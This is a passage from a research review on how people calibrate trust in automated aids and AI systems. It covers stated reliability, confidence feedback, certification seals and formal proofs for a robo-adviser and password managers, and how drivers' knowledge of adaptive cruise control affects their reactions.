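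A longer experiment found that understating an aid's reliability affected people's judgements for longer than overstating it. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015) had people do two tasks at once with an automated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. They described the aid as 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, and followed some people for two days and others for four. At the start, everyone expected about the reliability they had read. After the first day, people who had read 90 per cent judged the aid's reliability about correctly. People who had read 60 per cent still underestimated it at the end of the experiment, even those who used the aid for four days.

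One possible explanation is that people tend to underestimate imperfect automation anyway. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, some users expect automation to be flawless, so its errors count heavily against it. This would lower inflated expectations towards the automation's true reliability and keep low expectations low. Despite their different opinions, all three groups in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments used the aid in much the same way, and most kept up or increased their use as they gained experience.

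Developers cannot safely assume that experience will correct an overstated claim of reliability. Users of an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time see many errors in a day. Suppose instead that a system fails once in 1,000 uses and its maker claims once in 10,000. After 100 uses, about 90 per cent of users will have seen no failure. Their experience gives them no reason to doubt the claim, although the system fails ten times as often as they think.

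Psychologists who study risky choices call the underlying problem the description-experience gap. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read its odds and too little when they learn from experience, partly because many who learn by trying never encounter it. If a system fails once in 50 uses, about two-thirds of users will see no failures in their first 20 uses and may think it never fails. The other third will see at least one failure, which makes the observed rate at least 5 per cent, more than double the true rate of 2 per cent.

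A stated reliability figure is therefore most useful when operators have little experience with a system. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier research in which operators without reliability information formed unrealistic expectations of an automated system, while those who had it trusted and relied on the system more appropriately. An overall figure may still be too coarse to guide operators, because an aid that often raises false alarms calls for a different response from one that often misses targets, even if both are 80 per cent reliable. In the paper's own experiment, on detecting underwater mines, operators also learned how the balance between the aid's false alarms and misses changed.

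In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people watched a simulated robot in virtual reality and judged its reliability before they had enough evidence.

### When reliability changes

In the experiments described so far, the system's true reliability was fixed. Software updates can change it, and some systems improve as they collect more data. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues in *Human Factors*, examined how such changes affect trust. The 98 participants played geologists who had to decide whether an image of coloured squares contained more blue or more orange, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the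 other, by ten points a block. Participants knew that its accuracy might vary from place to place, but not in which direction.

Trust eventually fell in the group with the declining aid. It also fell in the group with the improving aid and did not recover even when the aid had become perfect. Rittenberg and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which 49 people began with a 70 per cent reliable aid that reached 100 per cent in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that developers should not release a system that will improve with use until it is reasonably reliable, and that about 70 per cent is a sensible minimum, though the figure may differ between uses.

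The evidence for a particular threshold is weak. The people who began at 70 per cent came from a separate round of recruitment, so the comparison between the two starting points was not randomised. They also trusted the aid less in the first block than people whose aid was only 50 per cent reliable did, which is hard to explain if a good start builds trust.

Participants in these experiments never found out whether the aid, or their own answer, had been right. That makes an improvement difficult to notice. Suppose a participant is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, and treats the aid as correct whenever it agrees with her. If the aid's accuracy is *a*, and its errors are independent of hers, then they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

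0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

To a participant who judges an aid by how often it agrees with her own answers, a 50 per cent reliable aid appears right 50 per cent of the time. A perfect aid appears right only 80 per cent of the time, because she counts each of her own errors against it. The aid's real improvement of 50 points therefore looks to her like 30. This explains why she would have had trouble seeing how good the aid had become, but not why trust fell. Rechkemmer and Yin similarly worry that people in their own study may have judged the model by how often it agreed with the participants' first guesses.

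People's accuracy rose as the aid improved, even though they said they trusted it less, so they were probably using its advice on at least some trials. Among those who started with the 70 per cent aid, trust grew, but accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 per cent even when the aid was perfect and they could have scored 100 by following it.

An earlier experiment suggests that the timing of errors affects people differently when they see the results of their actions. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people drive a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system and immediately showed them the results of their actions. The system's errors came in the first half of the session for some people, in the second half for others, and throughout for the rest. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the system and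 the lower they judged its reliability. This suggests that users can regain trust after early errors. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants did not, possibly because they could not see that the system had improved, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure that feedback was the reason.

### Learning with and without feedback

Two experiments from 2026 show how much feedback matters. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) tested whether explaining a system's limits at the start helps lay users judge it. The 418 British participants, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and region, each looked at 15 outputs from a program that estimates whether a skin mark is a melanoma. Every output included the photograph, a melanoma score, a map of the areas that had most influenced the result, and a reliability score, which indicated how closely the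 photograph resembled the program's training photographs.

Before starting, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples in which the program was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's result, even though the mark on the skin was the same.

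Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the program's actual performance, and measured it in six ways. In case-by-case ratings, people who saw examples of the program's limits differed in calibration from people who saw no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The groups also differed on a 30-question survey of trust in the system as a whole, but that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for other differences between people, such as their general readiness to trust AI. It made no difference whether the examples showed the program at its most or least confident.

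Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because they never learned which of the program's predictions were correct. They could compare its scores with one another and with a short lesson on spotting skin cancer, but they had no reliable way to discover an error.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that experience with the program influenced people more than the introduction did. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, against about 3 per cent for the introduction. However, the program's performance differed between sets, so someone who rated every case 70 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without having learned anything. The set of cases accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in the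 trust ratings themselves and the introduction for a further 5.4 per cent, which suggests that neither mattered much.

People learned far more when they got feedback after every case. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of moving coloured dots, followed by an AI's opinion about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that opinion. Participants judged whether the AI was right, and after each answer they found out whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching the animation didn't help, and the AI was right half the time. Participants could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence scores meant.

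Li and Steyvers gave four groups of people different kinds of AI. For the first group, 50 per cent confidence was the natural dividing line between right and wrong answers. The second group had an overconfident AI, for which the best dividing line was 75 per cent, and the third had an underconfident one, for which it was 25 per cent. The fourth group's AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

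| Confidence signal | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers found that people almost fully compensated for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 trials. In the reversed condition, 44 per cent of participants had still not learned the pattern by the end, compared with under 15 per cent in each of the other conditions. They counted participants as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials.

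To explain this learning, they fitted a model in which each person turns the AI's confidence, *c*, into her own estimate, *v*, of the chance that it is right:

ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust, or how far a user trusts the AI whatever its confidence score, and *w* is the user's sensitivity to the score. A user with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 would take the score at face value. At the start, the average values were about 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. When the AI's confidence was 50 per cent, the second term was zero and people's estimate was about 65 per cent, so they began with a mild bias in the AI's favour.

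After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the person's estimate. Suppose someone with an overconfident AI and a baseline trust of 0.62 sees it give 50 per cent confidence and get the answer wrong. Her estimate was 0.65, so the surprise is −0.65. The model's learning rate for mistakes in this condition was 0.46, so her baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.65, or about 0.30, and her estimate the next time the AI gives 50 per cent is about 0.58. By trial 50, average baseline trust in this condition was −1.9, and people thought the AI more likely right than wrong only when its confidence was above about two-thirds.

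The non-learners in the reversed condition ended with a sensitivity close to zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun treating it as a bad one. In practice, users may likewise ignore a misleading signal that would be valuable if they read it correctly.

Li and Steyvers made learning easier than it usually is. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time, and participants got the answer immediately. Outside the lab, a patient who gets a reassuring result from a skin-cancer app may wait months to learn whether it was right, or may never learn.

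### What short online tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. Li and Steyvers offered a bonus of one cent per correct answer, Yin and colleagues ten cents, and He and colleagues ten pence. Yin and colleagues found that the bonus made no difference, but they acknowledge that much higher stakes might. Trust is usually defined as involving exposure to loss, and participants had little to lose by following bad advice. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a reliability figure would make people feel safe riding in an automated car or trusting an automated system with their savings.

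The systems in these experiments also failed far more often than most products on sale. Most were between 50 and 100 per cent reliable, so people saw many errors within a few minutes. Even so, a careful observer would need about 70 cases with known outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a system advertised as 90 per cent accurate was right only 80 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues gave their participants 20 cases, and left the question of how long people take to notice such a mismatch to longer studies.

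Participants could not choose a different system, pay for this one or stop using it, and in the speed-dating and loan tasks they saw its advice whether they wanted it or not. These experiments can therefore measure reliance but not adoption. They also let participants concentrate on one task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not make people more accurate in using automated advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. It suggests that some earlier studies found a benefit because their participants were doing another task at the same time and may have had less time to check the advice. Drivers and nurses also usually have several tasks to do at once.

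Most participants had no special knowledge of the task. In Sanchez's simulator, people who had operated agricultural vehicles relied on the automated alarms less than people who had not.

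## Experiments on telling users about tests, certificates and proofs

A bank customer can learn how her robo-adviser was checked, for example that an outside body certified it or that its developers proved something about it, without learning how often its recommendations turn out well. Researchers have tested the effects of such information mostly with vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation. Participants read about a system, rate it and say what they would do with it, but few of them use it.

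### A certificate and a proof for a robo-adviser

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting 100,000 euros and being able to invest any part of it through an online bank. Three groups dealt with a program called FinBot, and a fourth dealt with a certified human adviser, Holger Müller. One FinBot group read nothing about how anyone had checked the program. Another read that TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety tests, had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof showed it worked correctly.

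Participants read warnings that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes. But in the text about the proof, participants also read that FinBot "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver". That is a much broader claim than the proof Tausch and colleagues had in mind would support, since it covers only whether the recommended portfolio suits the customer's appetite for risk.

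After a simulated interview about their finances and preferences, participants saw a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They decided how much money to hand over and then filled in questionnaires.

| Measure (average unless stated) | No assurance | Certified | Verified | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
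| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Investment, euros | 51,673 | 54,454 | 56,020 | 59,696 |
| Median investment, euros | 50,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 62,500 |

Perceived dependability is the measure closest to perceived safety. Participants rated it on scales such as "unpredictable" to "predictable", and the three robots scored almost the same. Trust did not differ detectably either. The only clear difference was in self-rated understanding, where people whose robot had a proof scored 0.35 points higher than people who had read nothing about checking. People with the certified robot scored in between, and their difference from either group could be due to chance.

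This gain is odd because a proof that FinBot works gives a customer almost no information about how it picks investments. Tausch and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign of a clearer mental model, and suggest that verification could speed up learning that otherwise takes long experience. But the scores are self-ratings, and participants never had to predict what FinBot would recommend to a given customer.

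The feeling of understanding did not carry over into trust either. Across all participants, those who felt they understood their adviser tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.35). If that feeling caused the trust, a gain of 0.35 points in understanding should have raised trust by about 0.15 points. But people with the verified robot trusted it 0.12 points less than people with the unassured one. Allowing for chance, the true effect on trust probably lies between a loss of about 0.34 and a gain of 0.10, so a gain of 0.15 is unlikely. Something else, such as familiarity with investing, may make people both more sure that they understand an adviser and more willing to trust it.

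### Was the proof decisive for investment?

The paper's subtitle is a question about whether verification is irrelevant to trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". The evidence for "decisive" is the median investment, which was 15,000 euros higher for the verified robot than for the others. The average investment was only about 4,300 euros higher than for the unassured robot, and a difference of that size between the three groups would arise by chance more than half the time. A rank-based test, which suits such uneven data better, did not find a difference either.

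The median can jump like this because investments bunched at round sums such as 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000 euros. In a group of 133 people, the median is the 67th investment in order of size. If that is the last in a cluster at 50,000 euros, a single person switching to a larger sum can raise the median to the next amount anyone chose.

Individual investments had a standard deviation of about 31,000 euros. With groups of this size, the effect of the proof on the average investment could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 3,000 euros to a gain of about 12,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that proofs are decisive in attracting money, but it doesn't show that they are useless either, since a bank might care very much about a gain of 12,000 euros per customer.

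Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal might affect behaviour unconsciously, so that people invest more without reporting more trust, but the data do not establish that investment rose. They also report that people gave significantly more to the human adviser than to the three robots taken together. However, the published test covers 257 people, the number who dealt with either the human or the unassured robot. It therefore seems to show only that people gave more to a human with a certificate than to a robot they had read nothing about.

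Tausch and colleagues think the assurances may have had little effect because participants overlooked them or did not understand them, or because people do not care much about quality when the money is imaginary. They plan a new experiment with a financial incentive and a fuller explanation of the proof.

 

Unchanged trust may also have been reasonable. The certificate came with a warning that it did not ensure correct results, and a proof about risk preferences has little bearing on whether an investment makes money. Participants with the verified robot also saw the same portfolio description as everyone else, which included cryptocurrencies even for cautious people who had asked for safety.

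### What a gain or a loss did

At the end, participants learned how their investment had done over five imaginary years. Half had gained 10 per cent a year, or about 61 per cent in total, and half had lost 3 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent in total. Participants read that the results were due to the state of the market and the adviser's strategy.

News of a gain or loss affected people far more than the assurances had. Average perceived dependability was 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, a difference of 1.49 points, whereas the three robots had differed by at most 0.04. Trust also differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because returns depend on many things besides the adviser's quality. Five years of returns provide some evidence of an adviser's skill, but none about whether it respects a customer's preferences,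 which is what the proof covers.

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) told people how well an AI system's training examples had been labelled. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which raised trust in the system unless people saw that it was biased.

Tausch and colleagues also expected assurances such as a proof to make customers feel more let down by a loss, but they found little sign of this. After a loss, perceived dependability and mistrust changed by similar amounts whichever adviser people had. The drop in trust did vary by adviser, but pairwise comparisons found no reliable differences. Tausch and colleagues suspect that the human adviser, who started with the most trust, lost the most. Only 60 to 73 people per adviser experienced a loss, so the study could have missed a modest backlash. The warnings about what each assurance left out may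 also have kept expectations low.

### Asking people whether they want a proof

Research on password managers seems more encouraging. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) first interviewed 15 people. Ten of them tried a version of an existing product with a green icon beside the features that developers could verify, and the other five used the ordinary version. Those who saw the icon said they would trust a verified password manager more than an unverified one.

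Carreira and colleagues then surveyed 200 people, asking them to imagine they were considering a password manager and to rate whether various features would make them more willing to use it. The researchers avoided the term "formal verification" and described the program as mathematically correct, with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof.

| Feature | Share who agreed it would make them more willing |
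|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a familiar, trustworthy company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Has support materials | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

Carreira and colleagues invented a certifying body, the Password Manager Security Group, to see whether people would agree with anything that sounded good. Three-quarters of participants endorsed its certificate, and mathematical correctness scored only ten points higher. One participant chose mathematical correctness "because mathematics doesn't lie". The description also told people that the features were trustworthy, which gave away part of the answer.

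Carreira and colleagues conclude from these results that users seem more willing to use a verified password manager than an unverified one, but the survey did not compare the two. All respondents rated the same list, and none had to choose between products or read about one that lacked a proof.

Most people surveyed can agree that a proof would make them more willing to install a product, even when it would change few of their decisions. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would install a password manager anyway, 55 never would, and five would install it only if it had a proof. The 40 could truthfully agree that a proof makes them more willing, and so could many of the 55, though they still wouldn't install it. Agreement in the survey might then reach 85 per cent. In an experiment that described a verified product to one group and an unverified product to another, 45 per cent of the first group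 and 40 per cent of the second would be willing to install it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group.

The question also draws attention to a feature that people might otherwise ignore. FinBot's customers had to notice the proof among other details and decide whether it mattered, with no unverified robot for comparison. Someone comparing two products side by side in a shop is closer to the survey participants' position. Answers to a direct question may therefore be a fair guide to what people would like to see on a label, but they are poor evidence of how much the label would change what people do.

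Carreira and colleagues also described failures that a proof could prevent and asked people whether each would make them stop using a password manager. While 96 per cent said they would stop using it if outsiders could read the stored passwords, only 54.5 per cent said so if the program created a password that ignored their chosen rules. These answers show which failures people fear, but not whether they want a proof against them, because a good record or thorough testing might satisfy them just as well.

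### Labels for AI systems

Certification labels for AI have produced conflicting results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each participant chose a low-stakes situation, such as music recommendations, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis, and rated the AI in both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label.

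| | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four ratings rose by about 5 to 9 points. However, participants could see exactly what had changed between their two ratings and might have felt they ought to respond to it. No comparison group rated the AI twice without a label, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of being asked again. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that future work compare separate groups. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though the researchers state that they designed and analysed it independently.

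*Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a simple label raised trust in AI and the intention to use it. But in *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not change trust, which rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, although they understood these the least.

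It makes sense that the issuer matters, because a certificate from a lax issuer provides little information. Suppose a customer thinks an AI system is as likely to be good as bad. If the certifier passes 90 per cent of good systems and 10 per cent of bad ones, a certificate should raise her estimate that the system is good from 50 to 90 per cent. If the certifier instead passes 80 per cent of bad systems, her estimate should rise to only about 53 per cent. Nearly half of the participants in the Swiss survey wanted the government to award labels, 37 per cent wanted a non-governmental organisation to do it, and only 5 per cent chose a company.

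Seals may also have less effect when people already trust the product. Tausch and colleagues cite research on websites that found a "trust tipping point", above which a seal adds nothing. This could explain why labels help in some studies but not others. It also fits the larger gains that Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes systems, where initial trust was low.

### What people think a seal covers

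A label can raise trust for the wrong reason. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, an early seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of the quality of the goods, a mismatch Houston and Taylor called the expectation gap. Although the seal's assurance was correct as far as it went, it made the shoppers' mental model less accurate in one respect.

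The same thing can happen with labels for AI. One of the four headings on the Digital Trust Label is "reliability", which requires the provider to, for example, protect the continuity of the service. An AI system that is always available but often wrong could meet that requirement. Someone who takes "reliability" to mean how often the system is right would be misled by a truthful label. Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 interviewees whether the criteria matched their expectations. Eleven said "security" did, eight said "reliability" did, and only two said "fair user interaction" did.

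Several interviewees noticed that the label contained no measure of accuracy. One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99 per cent of the time or only 80, and some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels that describe AI models, distinguished between trusting AI in general and trusting a label's description of a model's performance.

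Some users overestimate what formal verification covers. In the interviews by Carreira and colleagues, six of the ten people who saw the icon correctly named the password generator and the storage as verified, but three thought the whole program was, one of whom said this was because the icon appeared in several places. Half of the ten thought the icon was about security in general. In their earlier research agenda, Carreira and colleagues cite a similar mistake among cryptocurrency users, many of whom assumed that encryption made their payments untraceable.

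People who expect too much of a seal may later distrust it. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) examines how consumers become sceptical of web seals, and Tausch and colleagues cite it for the danger that unmet expectations will cause mistrust. Developers can reduce that risk by stating the limits of a claim beside it, as the texts about FinBot did. It is unknown whether those warnings also weakened the effect of the assurance, because every participant who read about a certificate or a proof also read a warning.

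### Telling people about faults and safeguards

Admitting faults does not always reduce trust. Khan and Buck (2019), in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, report an experiment in which 163 people watched a video about an imaginary drone that helped police find human traffickers. All the videos explained the drone's purpose. Some viewers also learned that it worked well most of the time but had rare faults, such as a blank screen for a few seconds. Others learned about safeguards, such as stabilizing sensors and an option for the operator to take over, and some learned about both faults and safeguards.

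Hearing about the safeguards raised ratings of the drone's ability by 0.37 points out of 7, and hearing about the faults raised them by 0.34. Viewers who heard about both gave ratings about 0.35 points higher than viewers who heard about neither, so the two messages together did no better than one. These figures come from a statistical model that also accounted for personal differences such as appetite for risk.

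The viewers had never flown a drone and may have imagined worse faults than a screen that goes blank for a few seconds, so hearing about rare faults reassured them. Their ratings of the drone's ability also depended on how strongly they believed that the police agency had protections in place if something went wrong, which resembles the effect of trust in the issuer of a seal.

Feedback about particular errors had a different effect. In another experiment by the same group, 57 people flew a drone in a video game and received warnings of system failures. Half of them learned after each warning whether it had been a false alarm. They trusted the system less than the others did and reported more negative emotions, but software that reads emotions from faces detected fear a smaller share of the time. Such software is crude, but the result suggests that people can trust a system less without being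 more afraid of it.

### When assurance corrects a mental model

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes students' use of a program that translates their written proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The program then displays its interpretation of each step in ordinary mathematical language, with a green mark if the step is correct. The translation can be wrong, in which case the computer checks something the student did not write, so students have to compare the interpretation with their own proof before the guarantee is useful to them.

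Guo and colleagues observed 23 students and asked them to rate their confidence in their proofs. When the program marked a doubtful proof as verified, the students' confidence did not rise immediately. One student who had rated her confidence at 2 out of 5 was simply surprised. Confidence rose after students compared each step with what they had meant. In 11 rounds of revision, students also found a mistake in their own work this way, because the program had silently corrected it and the verified step differed from theirs.

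The green marks discouraged the same checking. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, and in three cases they wasted work because they didn't notice that the program had verified something other than what they had written. Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know that formal code lay behind the feedback, although reading it told them nothing they needed. One said she trusted the system more because the code was there, but admitted she had learned little from it. Most of the students studied computing or mathematics, so people without that training would probably find the comparison harder.

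Assurance can make users' mental models more accurate if it includes a fact they can use to predict what the system will do, and if they can connect that fact to their own situation. For example, a customer told that "this program recommends high-risk portfolios only to people who accept risk" could spot a recommendation that breaks the rule. The phrase "mathematically proven", or a seal whose criteria she never reads, gives her no such fact and can make her surer of whatever she already believed.

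Test cases with their results make it easier for users to predict what a system will do. In the interviews for EUCA, a framework for explaining AI systems to the people who use them, lay participants asked to see test cases, especially extreme ones. This makes sense because an extreme case can show users where the system stops working, while ordinary cases mostly confirm what they already expect. For example, if a driver wrongly believes that her cruise control brakes for stopped cars, a test in which it drove into a parked van would correct her, but a certificate or a film of the car following moving traffic would not.

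## Driving studies: what drivers are told and how they then drive

A driver who learns that her cruise control does not respond to parked vans has to use that knowledge on the road, perhaps months later and within a few seconds. Researchers can test whether people manage this by describing the same system differently to different people, putting them in a simulator or an instrumented car, and recording where they look, when they take over and how close they come to a collision.

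### One cruise control, three descriptions

For his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Matthias Beggiato chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. Each group read a different description of adaptive cruise control. The correct description covered the situations the system would have trouble with, the idealised one left them out, and the over-critical one added problems that never occurred. All participants then used the same system to drive the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

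Participants also worked on a visual side task as they drove. Beggiato used the rate at which they completed it to measure situation awareness, or knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. A driver who expects trouble would presumably leave the side task alone and watch the road.

| Description | Mental model | Trust and acceptance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed close to what the system did | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the side task before difficult situations |
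| Problems left out | Moved towards the correct one | Slightly higher at first, then fell and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after they had met a problem once |
| Invented problems added | Moved towards the correct one | Lower at first, then rose | Extra caution had faded by the second drive |

The three groups ended with similar mental models, but their trust moved in different directions. Beggiato explains this by arguing that the more effort it takes to revise a mental model, the lower trust and acceptance become. This doesn't quite fit the drivers who had read about invented problems, because they also had to revise their mental models and their trust rose. Whether the surprise was pleasant or unpleasant seems to matter more than the effort. The drivers given the idealised description may also have lost confidence in whoever wrote it, but the experiment did not measure this.

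Concealing the problems increased trust only slightly and briefly. Beggiato concludes that drivers should get as much information as possible, since even exaggerated warnings did no lasting harm to trust. However, his participants had agreed to drive with the system three times, whereas a car buyer who reads an alarming list of faults can leave the feature off and never learn that the list was exaggerated.

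The attention results have a different weakness. The track was the same each time, so drivers may have done less of the side task partly because they remembered where problems had occurred. On a new road, they would have had to recognise the type of situation instead.

### Limits that drivers never meet

The second study in the thesis took place on real roads. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drive a test car over the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law. If *y* is the level after *n* drives, then

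*y*(*n*) = *a* × *n*ᵇ

where *a* is the level after the first drive and *b* sets how fast it changes. Each doubling of practice changes *y* by the same proportion, so the step from the first drive to the second is as large, proportionally, as the step from the fifth to the tenth. Most of the change therefore came early. Everything had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometres and three and a half hours of driving, and trust did not decline afterwards.

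All 15 people read the manual, so the study can't show how much the manual contributed. Limits described in the manual that drivers never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models, as the invented problems had in the simulator. Forgetting the invented problems made the mental models more accurate, but forgetting the real limits made them less accurate. A driver cannot easily tell these cases apart, since in both she has read a warning about something that hasn't happened. A driver who believes that her cruise control brakes for stopped cars might once have read that it does not, and forgotten it over months of uneventful driving.

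Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding drivers of the system's limits. Manser and colleagues tested a similar idea in their simulated self-driving cars. For half of the 48 participants, a dashboard icon turned yellow, flashed and beeped whenever the car had difficulty, for example with faded lane lines. These participants understood the car no better than the others, and trusted it neither more nor less. But the signal did not identify the problem, so a more specific reminder might work better.

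A training video shown before the first drive seemed more useful. Average scores on the knowledge questions rose from 43.5 to 60.7 per cent. Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone saw the video and had already answered the same questions once.

Drivers may also remember a limit better if they experience it. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) had 16 novices drive a simulator four times, about a week apart. Each drive included five situations at the edge of what adaptive cruise control can handle. One group faced only routine situations of this kind, and the other also faced rare ones. Understanding improved with exposure, especially in the group that faced rare situations, but that group also trusted the system less and found driving with it more demanding.

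This group's trust was lower, whereas trust grew among Beggiato's correctly informed drivers even though they met problems on every drive. This is perhaps because Beggiato's drivers had read about the problems beforehand, but 16 people are too few to settle it. Pradhan and colleagues also point out that nobody has a safe way to give ordinary drivers this experience.

### Knowing the limits and reacting in time

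For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's report *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), Gaspar, Carney and colleagues tested whether drivers with better mental models react sooner. All 78 participants had some experience of adaptive cruise control and learned how to switch on and adjust the simulated version. Half also received detailed information about what it could and could not do. This half scored 93 per cent on a knowledge test before driving, compared with 66 per cent for the other half.

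The simulated drives then included situations that might exceed the system's abilities.

| Event | Did the system respond? | Who switched it off more often? | Who was faster, among those who did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motorcycle ahead | No | Taught drivers | Taught drivers |
| Work zone | No | No difference | Taught drivers |
| Vehicle ahead, off-centre in the lane | No | No difference | Taught drivers |
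| Slow vehicle ahead | Yes, it began to slow the car | Taught drivers | No difference |

In two of the three events that the system missed, untaught drivers were just as likely as taught drivers to switch it off, presumably because they could see that the car was not slowing down. But they took longer and came much closer to the obstacle. At a closing speed of 50 kilometres an hour, each second of delay brings the car about 14 metres closer. There were few collisions, but the untaught drivers had more of them.

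The speed comparison covers only drivers who switched the system off. More untaught than taught drivers never switched it off for the motorcycle, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst reactions and probably understates the gap between the two groups.

Even when the system was already slowing for the vehicle ahead, the taught drivers were more likely to switch it off. They seem to have become more cautious in general as well as better informed. Taking over requires very little effort, so this was sensible, but a driver who did it every time would get little use from the feature.

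Gaspar and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of information produced large differences in drivers' knowledge and then in their driving. Their design does not quite support this, because they assigned people to groups based on their answers to a screening questionnaire rather than at random. The drivers who received the detailed information may have known more, or driven more carefully, from the start.

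Knowledge also mattered in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), which compared users and non-users of the feature, 26 people in total. Users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but the study found no effect of their trust in it. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a modest one.

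However, teaching drivers does not always work. In *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) describe an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which printed information similar to a user's manual did not help drivers recognise when to take over and did little to change their mental models. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) calls the evidence linking knowledge of limits to trust and reliance mixed, and doubts that teaching drivers one limit after another is practical.

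### When the car fails or hands back control

A highly automated car steers, brakes and overtakes by itself. It may reach a limit that its designers foresaw and ask the driver to take control (a takeover request), or it may malfunction without warning. Researchers at Ulm University compared these events in two simulator experiments.

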